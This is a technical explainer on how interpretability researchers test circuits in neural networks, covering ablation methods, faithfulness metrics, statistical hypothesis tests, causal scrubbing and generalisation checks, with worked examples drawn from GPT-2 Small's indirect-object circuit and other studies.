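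### When the circuit becomes a separate program

A constant stand-in lets the researcher throw the removed parts away. A component typically begins by multiplying its inputs by weights and adding a bias. Write *k* for the inputs that come from kept components and *r* for those that come from removed ones:

*W*ₖ*a*ₖ + *W*ᵣ*a*ᵣ + *b*

If a constant *ā*ᵣ replaces *a*ᵣ, the middle term no longer changes, and the bias can absorb it:

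*b*′ = *b* + *W*ᵣ*ā*ᵣ

The remaining expression, *W*ₖ*a*ₖ + *b*′, does not include the removed components. In the example *b* is −1, and the new bias *b*′ is −1 when they are replaced with zero, 0 with the task mean and −0.75 with the broad mean. The resulting programs are ReLU(*x* − 1), ReLU(*x*) and ReLU(*x* − 0.75). The task mean gives the simplest program, with no threshold to explain, but its output differs from the original network's on every input where *x* is positive and *z* is 0.

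In a transformer, researchers often compute a separate mean for each token position, so the folded bias becomes a table with one row per position. Li and Janson (2024) point out in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* that if only the longest prompt in a dataset reaches a position, the "mean" there is that prompt's own value and reveals information about that prompt. They pooled the later positions to avoid this.

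Resample ablation requires keeping the full network, or at least a large store of its past activations, to supply the replacement activations. If these come from hand-picked partner sentences, a store isn't enough, because each new sentence needs its own partner and another run of the full network.

Edge ablation with constant stand-ins also lets the circuit run as a separate program, since each component can fold the constants it receives into its own bias. But an MLP may receive a head's real output while another head receives the constant that replaces it, so the program has to compute a separate sum of inputs for each component, as in Edge Pruning.

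### Layer normalisation

Most transformers rescale the residual stream before each component reads it. This step, layer normalisation, makes the circuit depend on the parts that are missing. In the simplified form that Li and Janson use, it divides the stream at each position by its length:

LN(*r*) = *r* / ‖*r*‖

Let *k* be the sum of everything the kept components have written and *s* the sum of the stand-ins. A component then reads (*k* + *s*) / ‖*k* + *s*‖. The stand-ins contribute *s* / ‖*k* + *s*‖, which varies even if *s* is constant, because *k* changes with the input, so the bias can't include it. The separate program has to keep *s* as a vector, add it to the stream, and recompute the length each time.

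That takes little computation, but the choice of *s* can have large effects. Suppose a stream has two directions, and the next component reads it after it has been divided by its length. The kept components write either 3 or 1 in the first direction, and the removed ones always write 4 in the second. In the full model, the next component reads 3/5 = 0.6 or 1/√17 ≈ 0.24 in the first direction, so the two cases are easy to distinguish. With zero ablation, it reads 3/3 = 1 or 1/1 = 1, so the two cases look identical even though the kept components write the same values as before. A constant of 4 in the second direction would have preserved the difference. Real streams have hundreds of directions, so a total loss like this is unlikely, but later components will still receive their inputs at the wrong scale.

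One could instead take the scaling factor from a run of the full model on the same input, but the circuit would then no longer be running in isolation, because a number that depends on everything outside it would enter at every layer.

### The indirect-object circuit

Most of the evidence on how much these choices matter comes from one circuit, which Kevin Wang and colleagues traced by hand in GPT-2 Small in 2022. The circuit performs the indirect-object task, where the model has to name Mary as the person John gave an apple to. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, count 26 of the model's 144 attention heads in the circuit and describe the main groups.

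Name Mover heads produce the answer by attending from the end of the sentence to earlier names and raising the logits of the names they attend to. Without other heads, they might copy "John". S-Inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, here John) prevent this by using the repetition of "John" to change the Name Movers' queries so that those heads attend more to "Mary". The circuit also contains Negative Name Movers, which lower the logits of names, and Backup Name Movers, which take over when the main heads fail.

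Wang's team treated only attention heads as components, reasoning that the task consists of moving information between positions. They treated the MLPs as part of the path from one head to the next and left them in place, so an isolated run of this circuit still contains all twelve. To test the circuit, the team replaced the output of every head outside it with a mean for each token position. They computed the means from sentences with the same grammar but three different names instead of a repeated one, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". With these replacements, the circuit kept 87 per cent of the full model's logit difference.

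### One circuit, many scores

That 87 per cent may depend on the test as well as the circuit. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) kept the circuit fixed and varied the test. They list six choices in designing such a test: how large the components are, whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths, what value to put in place of the ablated activations, which token positions to cover, whether to remove information or restore it, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices.

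Some of these choices determine whether the run isolates the circuit. A researcher can run the model on the normal sentence and overwrite everything outside the circuit, so the sentence can influence the output only through the circuit. Or they can run it on the corrupted sentence and restore the circuit's activations from a normal run. Both methods are supposed to reproduce the model's behaviour, but in the second, the restored signals can spread through edges outside the circuit.

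Wang and colleagues specified their circuit as a set of edges but tested it by ablating nodes. Ablating nodes lets every kept head take input from every earlier kept head, even where the circuit has no edge between them, so it tests a larger circuit than the one claimed. When Miller and colleagues ablated all the edges outside the circuit, the scores rose substantially. With the token positions that the circuit specifies, the median score was well over 100 per cent. This version is the closest match to the original hypothesis, and its result suggests that the circuit favours the right name much more strongly than GPT-2 Small does. Ablating at every token position, instead of only at those the circuit specifies, consistently lowered the scores.

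Resampling from the three-name sentences also gave lower scores than averaging over them, though the difference was statistically clear only for nodes, not for edges. Averaging over more sentences raised the score, perhaps because the mean of a small sample still reflects particular names. The circuit also scored higher on sentences that begin "When John and Mary" than on those that begin "When Mary and John", with John as the subject in both.

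The circuit's score also depended on whether the averaging came before or after the division. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two sentences, and the circuit has 2 on both. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's average gives 2/2.5, or 80 per cent. Calculating a percentage for each sentence and then averaging them gives (50 + 200)/2, or 125 per cent. Wang's team used the first method. The second gave substantially higher figures on the real data.

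The example also shows how a good average can hide poor results on individual sentences. Miller and colleagues found that scores for the middle half of the sentences spanned up to 50 percentage points, and that a few extreme cases scored tens of thousands of per cent. The extremes probably don't matter much, since the score is a ratio that becomes very large when the full model barely prefers either name. The spread in the middle is more worrying, because if a circuit scores far too high on some sentences and far too low on others, part of its good average comes from errors that cancel out.

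Two other circuits were just as sensitive. One is the docstring circuit, which a small attention-only model uses to name the next argument in a Python function's documentation. With edge ablation, this circuit did much better with means than with resampled values. Restricting it to the token positions in its original description lowered the score sharply, which suggests that much of its computation happens at other positions.

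The other circuit retrieves whether a famous athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. With mean ablation of the whole model, accuracy falls to about 33 per cent, the same as guessing. With resample ablation it falls to 0, because the partner sentence always names an athlete from a different sport and so supplies a specific wrong answer. The circuit itself did well with mean ablation but also scored 0 with resample ablation. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't refute the study that proposed the circuit, because the aim of that study was to locate where the model retrieves the fact, not to find a complete circuit.

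### Does the ablation define the task?

Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts doesn't have one correct circuit until someone specifies the ablation, because the ablation partly determines the task. Their clearest evidence comes from the Tracr model that computes the proportion of *x*'s so far. The only useful information one of its edges carries is the position of each character. Positions are the same on every input, so resampling preserves this information and the circuit can leave the edge out, but zero ablation destroys it, so the circuit has to include the edge.

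Conmy and colleagues had used the zero-ablation circuit as the correct answer while searching with resampled values, and their search methods appeared to make mistakes. Miller's team used the circuit that resampling requires as the correct answer instead, and adapted all three search methods to work on edges. All three recovered the circuits for this program and the list-reversing program without error.

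Mean and resample ablation both preserve whatever is constant across the comparison sentences. In the indirect-object task, this includes the fact that the next word should be a name. Miller and colleagues therefore recommend zero ablation if the circuit should include the mechanism that makes the model output a name, and mean ablation if the aim is to learn how the model selects the right name. Their advice on mean ablation depends on the dataset used to compute the mean, so the test is well defined only when that dataset is specified. A mean over ordinary web text, for example, would also remove the information that a name should come next, just as the broad mean removed most of the lift in the example with *z*.

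The same applies to claims about size. Arora and colleagues tested their small circuit for subject–verb agreement while holding every other neuron at its mean over the task data. The means preserve anything those other neurons do identically on every sentence, but the circuit's size doesn't include it. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* also uses mean ablation, and describes it as a weaker test than causal scrubbing, which resamples activations according to a detailed hypothesis about the circuit.

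Miller and colleagues' conclusion seems right about the value of the stand-in, but it doesn't cover all of their results. Including or excluding position changes what the circuit has to do. Averaging over ten sentences instead of a hundred, or taking a ratio before averaging instead of after, only affects the measurement, and a researcher can fix these problems by using more data and reporting the spread. Whether to test edges or nodes depends on how the circuit is specified. As Miller and colleagues say, a circuit specified as edges at particular positions needs a test with edges at those positions.

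### Choosing the constant that does least damage

Poor performance after an ablation can have two causes, which Li and Janson call deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes information that the component carried. Spoofing occurs when the replacement value gives the rest of the model false information, either by making one input look like another or by combining signals that no real input would produce together. Only the effect of deletion indicates how much the model needs the component. In Li and Janson's example, a classifier relies on one component to tell two inputs apart. If the information is removed, the best output is 50 per cent for each label, with a loss of about 0.69. If the component's value from the other input is substituted, the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of 100 per cent, and the loss is infinite.

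Their proposal, optimal ablation, is to use the constant that does the least damage:

*â* = the value of *a* that minimises E[ *D*( *M*(*X*) ‖ *M*(*X*; *a*) ) ]

Here *M*(*X*) is the full model's prediction on a task input, *M*(*X*; *a*) is its prediction with the component's output fixed at *a*, and *D* is the KL divergence. Like zero, *â* carries no information about the current input. It also does at least as well as any other stand-in that is independent of the input, because the loss from a randomly drawn stand-in is an average of the losses from the constants it might be, and an average can't be lower than its lowest member. There is no formula for *â*, so Li and Janson start at the task mean and improve it by gradient descent. The mean would be the best constant if everything after the component were linear and the loss were a squared distance, but neither holds in a transformer.

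They first ablated single components of GPT-2 Small on the indirect-object task. For the median component, the loss from optimal ablation was 33 per cent of the loss from mean ablation, 18 per cent of that from resampling and 11 per cent of that from zero ablation. All four methods remove the component's information about the input, so they argue that the extra loss from the other three is entirely spoofing. If so, most of a typical component's apparent importance under the older methods came from the value that replaced its output.

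The differences were also large for whole circuits. With 1,000 edges, the best circuits had 62 per cent lower loss under optimal ablation than under mean ablation, and 88 per cent lower than under resampling. Their loss was also 32 per cent lower than with hand-picked partner sentences. The proof doesn't cover that method, because a partner shares most of its words with the original sentence.

Resampling did particularly badly on the indirect-object task, partly because its sentences follow several templates. The activation at "bone" may be replaced with the activation at "long" from an unrelated sentence. Resampling did far less damage on the dates task, where every sentence has the same structure. Hand-picked partner sentences avoid the problem, but some behaviours don't allow them. For example, "Paris is not a city" has one more word than "Paris is a city", so every word after "is" lines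 up with the wrong word. Replacing activations with a constant avoids this because it doesn't require aligning two sentences.

Li and Janson are most persuaded by a comparison with circuits that researchers had found by hand. Under the other ablation methods, a search could find smaller circuits with 84 to 85 per cent lower loss than the hand-made indirect-object circuit. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29 per cent lower loss. They reason that careful manual work had probably found the important components, so a method that gives the manual circuits good scores is likely to be measuring the right thing. This is suggestive, but it relies on the manual circuits being good, and Conmy and colleagues had warned against using them as a standard. A more lenient test would also narrow the gap between a mediocre circuit and the best one.

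### Could a fitted constant help the circuit?

The fitted constants may perform part of the computation credited to the circuit. If the constants fold into the biases, as in *b*′ = *b* + *W*ᵣ*â*ᵣ, then optimal ablation amounts to retraining biases, much as Andrade did with one bias per circuit. This retraining is limited because Li and Janson allow each head only constants that it could output. When they search for circuits, they also use the same constant for a component at every position and for every later component that reads its output. They decided against a separate constant for each edge because it would add too many trainable parameters and might increase what the circuit can compute.

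Even so, a fitted constant can switch on a mechanism that the full model doesn't use. Suppose that the network computes

*y* = ReLU(*x* + *z* − 1) + *w*

where *w* is a copy of *x* and *z* is always 0 on the task. The ReLU term is then always 0, and *w* does all the work. Now take a circuit that keeps only the ReLU term and removes *z* and *w*. With task means nothing survives, which is the right verdict. With fitted constants of 1 for *z* and 0 for *w*, the circuit outputs exactly *x* and matches the full network perfectly, using a route that the network never takes on this task.

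Li and Janson acknowledge that optimal ablation may activate spare mechanisms, but they think this is unlikely to happen often, because a model that kept spare mechanisms for a complex task would be wasting capacity. The indirect-object task counts against this argument, since its Backup Name Movers are a spare mechanism.

They also tested random circuits, which should do well if fitted constants can create the behaviour out of anything. On the indirect-object task, random circuits of 400 to 500 edges had an average loss of 2.72 with fitted constants, compared with 0.18 for an optimised circuit. On the dates task the figures were 0.90 and 0.03. Both kinds of circuit got only 200 batches of fitting instead of the usual 10,000, although a smaller check suggested that more would not have helped the random ones much. The experiment is good evidence that constants can't turn arbitrary components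 into a working circuit. It is weaker evidence about a search that adjusts the circuit and the constants together, because such a search could find the one dormant route that a random choice would almost always miss. A researcher could look for this by checking whether each fitted constant lies within the range of values its component produces on real inputs. In the example, *z* = 1 would fail the check on task data.

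The target used to fit the constants also matters. Li and Janson fit them to the full model's predictions, so no circuit can score better than the model itself. Mueller and colleagues included optimal ablation in their MIB benchmark as a source of replacement values for circuit discovery, but they fit each constant to the language-modelling loss on the task data, which has the same drawback as training a mask on correct answers.

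### Later tests of the same choices

As of 2026, no method of replacing the omitted parts was always stricter or more lenient than the others. Zhang and colleagues tested circuits for the indirect-object and docstring tasks with the three main methods. The scores below are normalised logit differences, so 1 means the circuit's average logit difference matches the full model's.

| Circuit | Mean | Resample | Optimal |
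|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, found by hand | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| Indirect object, ACDC | 1.17 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Indirect object, Edge Pruning | 1.49 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Docstring, found by hand | 1.02 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Docstring, ACDC (129 edges) | 0.73 | 0.92 | 1.01 |

Resampling gives the lowest score for both circuits found by hand, while the mean gives the lowest for the ACDC docstring circuit. The Edge Pruning circuit is almost perfect with resampled values, which Zhang's team had used to select its size, but nearly 50 per cent too strong with means. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) tests circuits with resample ablation and treats the result as an upper bound on how well they could perform alone. That is hard to accept, because a mean-ablated circuit can run alone, and several of the circuits here score higher with means than with resampling.

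Zhang's team also checked how often each circuit repeated the model's mistakes. When means replaced the missing parts, the hand-made indirect-object circuit agreed with the model on 99.5 per cent of the sentences the model got right, but on only 15.2 per cent of those it got wrong. With resampling, agreement rose to 40.6 per cent on the model's mistakes and fell to 91.2 per cent on its correct answers. Optimal ablation had the lowest agreement on mistakes, at 10 per cent, even though it fits its constants to the model's own predictions. Mistakes are rare on this task, so reproducing them would improve the fit very little.

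Zero ablation is the easiest choice but the hardest to defend, because there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us? (2026)* points this out, although its main experiments use zero ablation. *CircuitKIT* compares six search methods on the indirect-object task, using both a patching score and the circuit's performance with everything else set to zero. One circuit scored 1.000 on patching but 0.217 under zero ablation, even though it contained two thirds of the heads in the standard account, more than any of the others. Another scored 1.000 under zero ablation and contained none of those heads. The comparison used a single random seed, so the exact figures may not hold up, but a perfect score for a circuit with no standard heads is a reason for caution about zero-ablation scores. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy (2026)*, a study of adapting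 language models to languages with little training data, suggests how this might happen. Zeroing everything outside a set of heads can remove components that were interfering with the answer, or leave behind a redundant copy of the mechanism.

The choice of replacement can matter much less when only a few components are missing. *Function Induction and Task Generalization (2025)* examines prompts whose examples add 1 to each correct sum, such as 1 + 1 = 3, and ablates the heads that supply the extra 1. Accuracy on the shifted sums fell to 0 per cent and accuracy on ordinary addition rose to 100 per cent, whether the heads' outputs were replaced with zeros, means or values chosen for each prompt. An isolated run replaces nearly all components at once, so the replacement values have far more influence.

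A better measure can also reduce the sensitivity to the choice of replacement. *Conditional Co-Ablation (2026)* tests methods for finding the Backup Name Movers, scoring each by how reliably it ranks a backup above other heads, where 0.5 is chance. Rankings from ablating heads one at a time scored from 0.60 with zeros to 0.75 with means. A ranking that accounts for which other heads are already ablated scored between 0.94 and 0.97 whether the replacement was zeros, means, resampled values or random noise.

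## Which hypotheses can an isolated circuit test?

Suppose a researcher has chosen a circuit and replacement values for the rest of the network, and the isolated circuit outputs "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". The weakest claim this could support is that the circuit is sufficient for the behaviour. A stronger claim is that it computes a specified algorithm, such as one in which the middle-layer head passes on whether the first noun is plural. The researcher may also predict how the circuit will behave on new inputs, such as sentences with ten words between the noun and the verb.

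Different results would refute each claim. Sufficiency fails if the full model chooses the right verb but the circuit, run alone on the same sentences, often doesn't. The claim about the algorithm can be false even when the circuit gets every sentence right. If the test sentences are all like "The keys to the cabinet" and "The key to the cabinet", a head that detects a plural noun anywhere in the sentence does as well as one that detects whether the first noun is plural. To tell the two algorithms apart, the researcher has to change a value inside the circuit or find an input on which they give different answers, such as "The key to the cabinets". A prediction about new inputs fails if the circuit doesn't do what the researcher said it would. If the prediction is also about the full model, it fails whenever the model and the circuit choose different verbs, regardless of which is right.

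### Do these parts suffice?

A circuit almost never matches the full model exactly, so researchers have to decide how large a mismatch counts against it. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) developed statistical tests for three properties a circuit should have: it preserves the model's performance, it contains everything in the model that matters for the task (localisation), and it has no unnecessary edges (minimality). Each test starts from a null hypothesis, a default assumption that the researchers keep unless the data would be very unlikely under it. A good circuit should lead them to keep the null hypothesis in some tests and reject it in others.

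| Test | Null hypothesis | What the circuit is compared with | Good result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence (preservation) | The circuit outscores the full model on between 40% and 60% of inputs | The full model on the same inputs | Null survives |
| Independence (localisation) | With the circuit removed, the remaining network's scores are unrelated to the full model's | The same scores, with the full model's shuffled among the inputs | Null survives |
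| Minimality (for each edge) | Removing the edge changes the score more than removing an irrelevant edge, over 90% of the time | Edges from random paths added to the circuit | Null survives for every edge |
| Sufficiency (preservation) | The circuit is more faithful than a random circuit less than 90% of the time | 100 random circuits of a chosen size | Null rejected |
| Partial necessity (localisation) | Removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random one at most 90% of the time | 100 random circuits of the same size | Null rejected |

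The minimality test needs irrelevant edges for comparison, but nobody knows in advance which edges are irrelevant. Shi and colleagues therefore add a random path from input to output to the circuit, assume that it contributes nothing, and measure how much the score changes when they remove one of its edges. They repeat this between 1,000 and 10,000 times to get a distribution of changes for irrelevant edges. For the sufficiency test, they build each random circuit by joining such paths until it has the chosen number of edges. With 100 random circuits and the usual 5 per cent significance level, the circuit being tested has to beat at least 96 of them to pass.

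They applied the tests to two circuits that the Tracr compiler had built into a model and four that researchers had discovered in trained transformers. Three of the discovered circuits are for the indirect-object, dates and docstring tasks. The fourth is for induction, the completion of a repeated sequence. For example, after "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", the model should predict "ley". The results of the three strictest tests are below. A small p-value means that the scores would be unlikely if the null hypothesis were true.

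| Circuit | Inputs on which the circuit outscores the model | Independence (p-value) | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse a list (compiled) | Always ties; pass | 1.000; pass | Pass |
| Proportion of *x*'s (compiled) | Always ties; pass | 1.000; pass | Pass |
| Induction | 3%; fail | 0.669; pass | Pass |
| Indirect object | 24%; fail | 0.01; fail | Fail |
| Dates | 7%; fail | 0.000; fail | Fail |
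| Docstring | 10%; fail | 0.01; fail | Disputed |

The docstring entry is disputed because the study's main results list the circuit as minimal, but an appendix reports that fewer than half of the circuit's edges differ significantly from irrelevant edges.

The compiled circuits pass every test, which is a useful check on the tests. The failures are harder to interpret because the equivalence test counts wins and ignores margins. A circuit with a logit difference of 3.99 on every sentence would fail if the model's was always 4.00, while one that scored 8 on half of the sentences and 0 on the rest would pass, despite describing the model far worse. A circuit passes the independence test when the data show no relation between the two sets of scores, and too little data can produce that result as easily as a good circuit can. The induction circuit, the only discovered one to pass, was tested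 on 40 sequences of text. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often their tests miss a real difference.

The minimality failures are the easiest to act on. The researchers removed edges one at a time, starting with the least important. They could remove about half of the edges in the dates circuit, and about a fifth in the indirect-object circuit, before faithfulness declined. Those edges were in the published circuits but contributed almost nothing to the match with the model.

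The discovered indirect-object and dates circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90 per cent of the model, and the discovered docstring and induction circuits beat random circuits containing 30 per cent. A small circuit can beat nine tenths of the network because removing edges at random is likely to remove an important one, and the ablation then passes misleading values from the corrupted sentence to later components. If only the proposed circuit can do the task, a random circuit should do well about as often as it contains the whole proposed circuit. The induction circuit came closer to this pattern than the docstring circuit did.

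The results for partial necessity depended on which parts of the model the random circuits could include. Removing any of the four discovered circuits did significantly more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size from the rest of the model. When the random circuits could include any part of the model, the docstring circuit no longer passed. For the indirect-object and dates tasks, removing the proposed circuit did more damage than removing the entire model. This happened when the removed parts were replaced with values from corrupted sentences but not when they were replaced with zeros, so Shi and colleagues conclude that damage alone is a poor measure of a circuit's quality. A model that receives only corrupted values is still processing one coherent sentence, whereas a model with only its circuit corrupted is processing a mixture of two.

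These tests give good evidence that the four discovered circuits aren't arbitrary pieces of their models. They can't rule out that a different circuit would also pass, and they don't show how the circuits work, because every score is based on the output.

### Do they compute the stated algorithm?

Testing an algorithm means checking its intermediate steps. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues developed a procedure for this at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and describe it in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*. The procedure starts from the idea, stated in Redwood Research's series of posts *Causal Scrubbing*, that a hypothesis about a network defines which of its activations can be resampled without affecting its behaviour. If a head carries only whether the first noun is singular or plural, its output on "The keys to the cabinet" should be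 interchangeable with its output on "The letters in the drawer".

To scrub the hypothesis about the keys, the researcher writes down the algorithm and matches each step to a component: the head signals whether the first noun is plural, and two later MLPs use that signal to raise the score of one verb form over the other. The program then picks a test sentence, say "The keys to the cabinet", and works backwards from the output. For the head, it picks another sentence at random from those with a plural first noun, runs the model on it and records the head's output. For each component outside the circuit, it picks any sentence, perhaps "The dog near the gates", because the hypothesis implies that those components don't matter. The later MLPs then run on a stream assembled from these recorded values, and the program computes the loss on "are", the right answer for the original sentence. It repeats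 this for many sentences and averages the losses.

In a deeper circuit, the program chooses a new sentence for each important component and then for the components that feed it, so a single output may combine values from dozens of sentences. In the induction circuit, for example, an early head marks each token with the one before it, and a later head attends to a token marked "Durs" and copies it. If this account is right, the early head's mark can come from any text that has "Durs" in the same place, even if the later head's other inputs come from different texts.

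This test is stricter than resampling everything outside the circuit, which leaves the values inside the circuit intact. A circuit with the right parts but the wrong description would pass an ordinary isolated run but should fail this test. For example, if the head also had to pass on which noun it was, swapping in its output for "letters" would damage the prediction.

The usual score is the share of the loss recovered:

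recovered = (*L*_base − *L*_scrubbed) / (*L*_base − *L*_model)

where *L*_model is the average loss of the untouched model, *L*_scrubbed is the loss after the swaps, and *L*_base is the loss of predictions that bear no relation to the input. If these are 1.0, 1.2 and 3.0, the hypothesis recovers 1.8/2.0, or 90 per cent. A high score means little without a specific hypothesis. Someone who claims that no two inputs are interchangeable anywhere allows no swaps, so they recover 100 per cent and have explained nothing.

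Researchers can make the hypothesis more specific by splitting a component. If they think an MLP computes a function *f*, they can write

MLP(*x*) = *f*(*x*) + (MLP(*x*) − *f*(*x*))

which is true for any *f*, and then claim that the term in brackets doesn't matter. Scrubbing replaces that term with its value on a random input and keeps *f*(*x*). If performance survives, the explanation accounts for what the MLP contributes to the behaviour and not merely for where the contribution comes from. Redwood's researchers did this in a small model that classifies sequences of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. They also used causal scrubbing to refine an account of induction in a small language model.

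### Can the average loss hide a different function?

A reader of Redwood's posts objected that equal losses don't imply equal functions. Suppose a network has learned to output sin *x*, and a researcher tests a hypothesis on data where the right answer is always 0. Over a full cycle, the network's mean squared error is the average of sin² *x*, which is 1/2. If the swaps turn the network into one that outputs cos *x*, its error is the average of cos² *x*, which is also 1/2. The hypothesis looks perfect because the loss hasn't changed, even though at *x* = 0 the original network outputs 0 and the scrubbed network outputs 1.

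Comparing the two outputs on each input before averaging fixes this. The mean of (sin *x* − cos *x*)² is 1, which shows that the two functions differ. Squared differences are never negative, so errors on different inputs can't cancel. The KL divergence that ACDC uses to compare a circuit with its model has the same advantage.

One of the method's authors replied that the loss has its uses. Much of a network's exact output may be noise, and a researcher who insists on matching it has to explain the noise as well. Taken to the extreme, they would have to explain the outputs of an untrained network, which does nothing interesting. The author also pointed out that matching outputs is no guarantee of a complete explanation. Consider a network that computes

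*y* = sin *x* + sin *x* − sin *x*

with a separate component for each term. A circuit that contains only the first component matches the network on every input and leaves out two thirds of it. GPT-2 Small's indirect-object circuit, with its Name Movers and Negative Name Movers, has this kind of structure.

The choice between comparing losses and comparing answers input by input matters mainly when the model is often wrong. If the model makes almost no errors, a circuit with the same loss must give almost the same answers. Otherwise, the choice should depend on the claim being tested. Loss is a reasonable measure for explaining why a model does well on a task, but a claim about the function the model computes requires comparing the circuit's answer with the model's on each input. The indirect-object circuit that Zhang and colleagues tested with mean ablation would do well on loss and worse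 on the input-by-input comparison, since it repeated few of the model's mistakes.

### Changing a value on purpose

Causal scrubbing swaps values that should be equivalent and checks that nothing changes. A researcher can also swap values that should differ and check that the output changes in the right way. *Causal Abstraction* provides the formal theory for this kind of test, treating the algorithm as a simplified causal model of the network.

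Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that it first computes *s* = *a* + *b* and then adds *c*. The researcher aligns *s* with some set of activations. The network outputs 9 on the input 2, 3, 4, and the hypothesized algorithm has *s* = 11 on the input 5, 6, 1. If the researcher copies the aligned activations from the second run into the first, the algorithm predicts 11 + 4 = 15. An output of 9 would show that those activations don't carry *s*, at least in a form that affects the answer, and an output of 12 would suggest that they carry the whole sum. The algorithm is an accurate abstraction of the network if the two agree under every such swap. If they agree on only some swaps, researchers can report the proportion. Testing whether a circuit is sufficient is a simpler case, in which the only intervention is to sever all the connections outside the circuit.

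The researcher still has to guess which activations to align with *s*. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations*, an introduction to the approach, warns that testing the wrong alignments may miss causal structure that exists. A failed swap therefore shows that the algorithm and the alignment are not both correct, but the algorithm might pass with a better alignment.

### Building the hypothesis and running it

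The hand-written curve detectors test an algorithm more directly, because the circuit being run is the hypothesis itself. *Curve Circuits*, by Nick Cammarata and colleagues, explains how earlier layers of the image classifier InceptionV1 build a family of ten neurons that each respond to curves at a particular orientation. Simple edge detectors combine into rough line detectors, which combine into better line detectors and early curve detectors, which in turn combine into the final curve detectors. At each stage, a neuron has positive weights from detectors of shapes that lie along its own curve. The ten neurons follow the same plan at different angles, so a circuit of around 50,000 parameters is simple enough to describe in a paragraph.

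To test this account, Chris Olah built the artificial network without looking at the original weights. The researchers showed both networks synthetic curves and measured how strongly each curve neuron responded. The artificial neurons' responses approximated those of the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations.

The artificial detectors were less robust to colour and texture than the originals, so the account explains how the network detects the shape of a curve but not everything involved in detecting one in a photograph. Testing on synthetic curves alone would not have revealed this. The test was also limited to neurons the researchers had already identified. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) uses sparse autoencoders to find further curve detectors that fill gaps in the original family and were not apparent from individual neurons. A hand-written circuit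 can thus confirm an algorithm for one set of neurons while other parts of the network perform related computations.

### Will the circuit predict behaviour on new inputs?

A circuit can match the full network on every task input and still fail on new inputs, as ReLU(*x*) did once *z* was no longer 1. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, looked for such failures in trained transformers. They simplified the computation that determines where an attention head attends, rather than deleting components, and then ran the simplified model. Interpretability researchers often make this kind of simplification so that a head is easier to read. It carries the same risk as extracting a circuit, because in both cases someone fits a smaller description to familiar data and hopes that it holds elsewhere.

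Their first models learned to close brackets. Each had two layers with one attention head per layer, and was trained on 200,000 sequences with 20 types of bracket, nested at most 10 deep. To predict a closing bracket, the model has to find the most recent opening bracket that is still unmatched. The models did this perfectly on familiar bracket patterns, almost perfectly on new patterns, and about 75 per cent of the time on sequences nested more deeply than any in training.

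The researchers then simplified the head in the second layer. One method kept only the few directions in which its queries and keys varied most, and another replaced each query and key with the nearest of a small set of typical ones. With four directions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar patterns but diverged considerably on new ones, which the original handled almost perfectly. With eight directions, it often failed at depths of 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded. The simplified head seems to have kept coarse information, such as whether the depth was odd or even, and lost finer distinctions that only the harder sequences required.

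A third simplification erred in the other direction, making the original model seem to generalise better than it does. The researchers made the head attend only to its highest-scoring position instead of spreading its attention over several. The simplified model matched the original except on the deeper sequences, where it was slightly more accurate. It had also passed the test on new patterns, so passing a test on one kind of unfamiliar input doesn't guarantee that a simplified model will match the original on other kinds.

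Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in larger models trained on Java to predict the next character of code. They simplified one head at a time, and the simplified models consistently agreed with the originals less on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was largest for predictions that require a precise lookup, such as repeating a variable name from earlier in the function. Simplifying one apparent induction head reduced agreement on repeated names to 75 per cent in Java and to as low as 61 per cent in the other languages. But Java code with deeper nesting produced no clear gap, perhaps because real code contains other clues about which bracket comes next.

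The models were small, and the study simplified only one head at a time. The researchers expect that simplifying a whole circuit might cause larger divergences, but they didn't test this. They compare the problem to research on the retina, where experiments with bars and grids missed neurons that respond only when an object moves differently from its background, and more data of the same kind would not have revealed what those neurons do.

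The most informative new inputs for testing a circuit are those for which rival accounts lead to different predictions. Andrade's test on 30 new photographs per category was a fair check against overfitting, but the categories were familiar. It is more impressive when researchers use a circuit to predict a specific failure and then find that failure in the full model. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* reports such a case for a bracket-counting circuit. Even then, the result supports the circuit only on the inputs tested, and a guarantee for all inputs requires a proof.

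### Moving a circuit to another task

If a network builds complicated operations from simpler ones, a circuit for a complicated operation should also be able to perform the simpler ones it is built from. In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) tested this on a transformer with about 58 million parameters that edits strings of symbols. Each input names an operation and gives the symbols to apply it to. The ten operations include copy, repeat (write the string twice), echo (write the last symbol one extra time), reverse, swap (exchange the first and last symbols) and shift (move the first symbol to the end).

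For each operation, the researchers learned a mask that selected which individual neurons to keep, and they replaced the activations of the other neurons with their means on that operation's data. Every circuit closely matched the full model on its own task, scoring at least 0.90, where 1 is a perfect match. They then ran each circuit on the other tasks.

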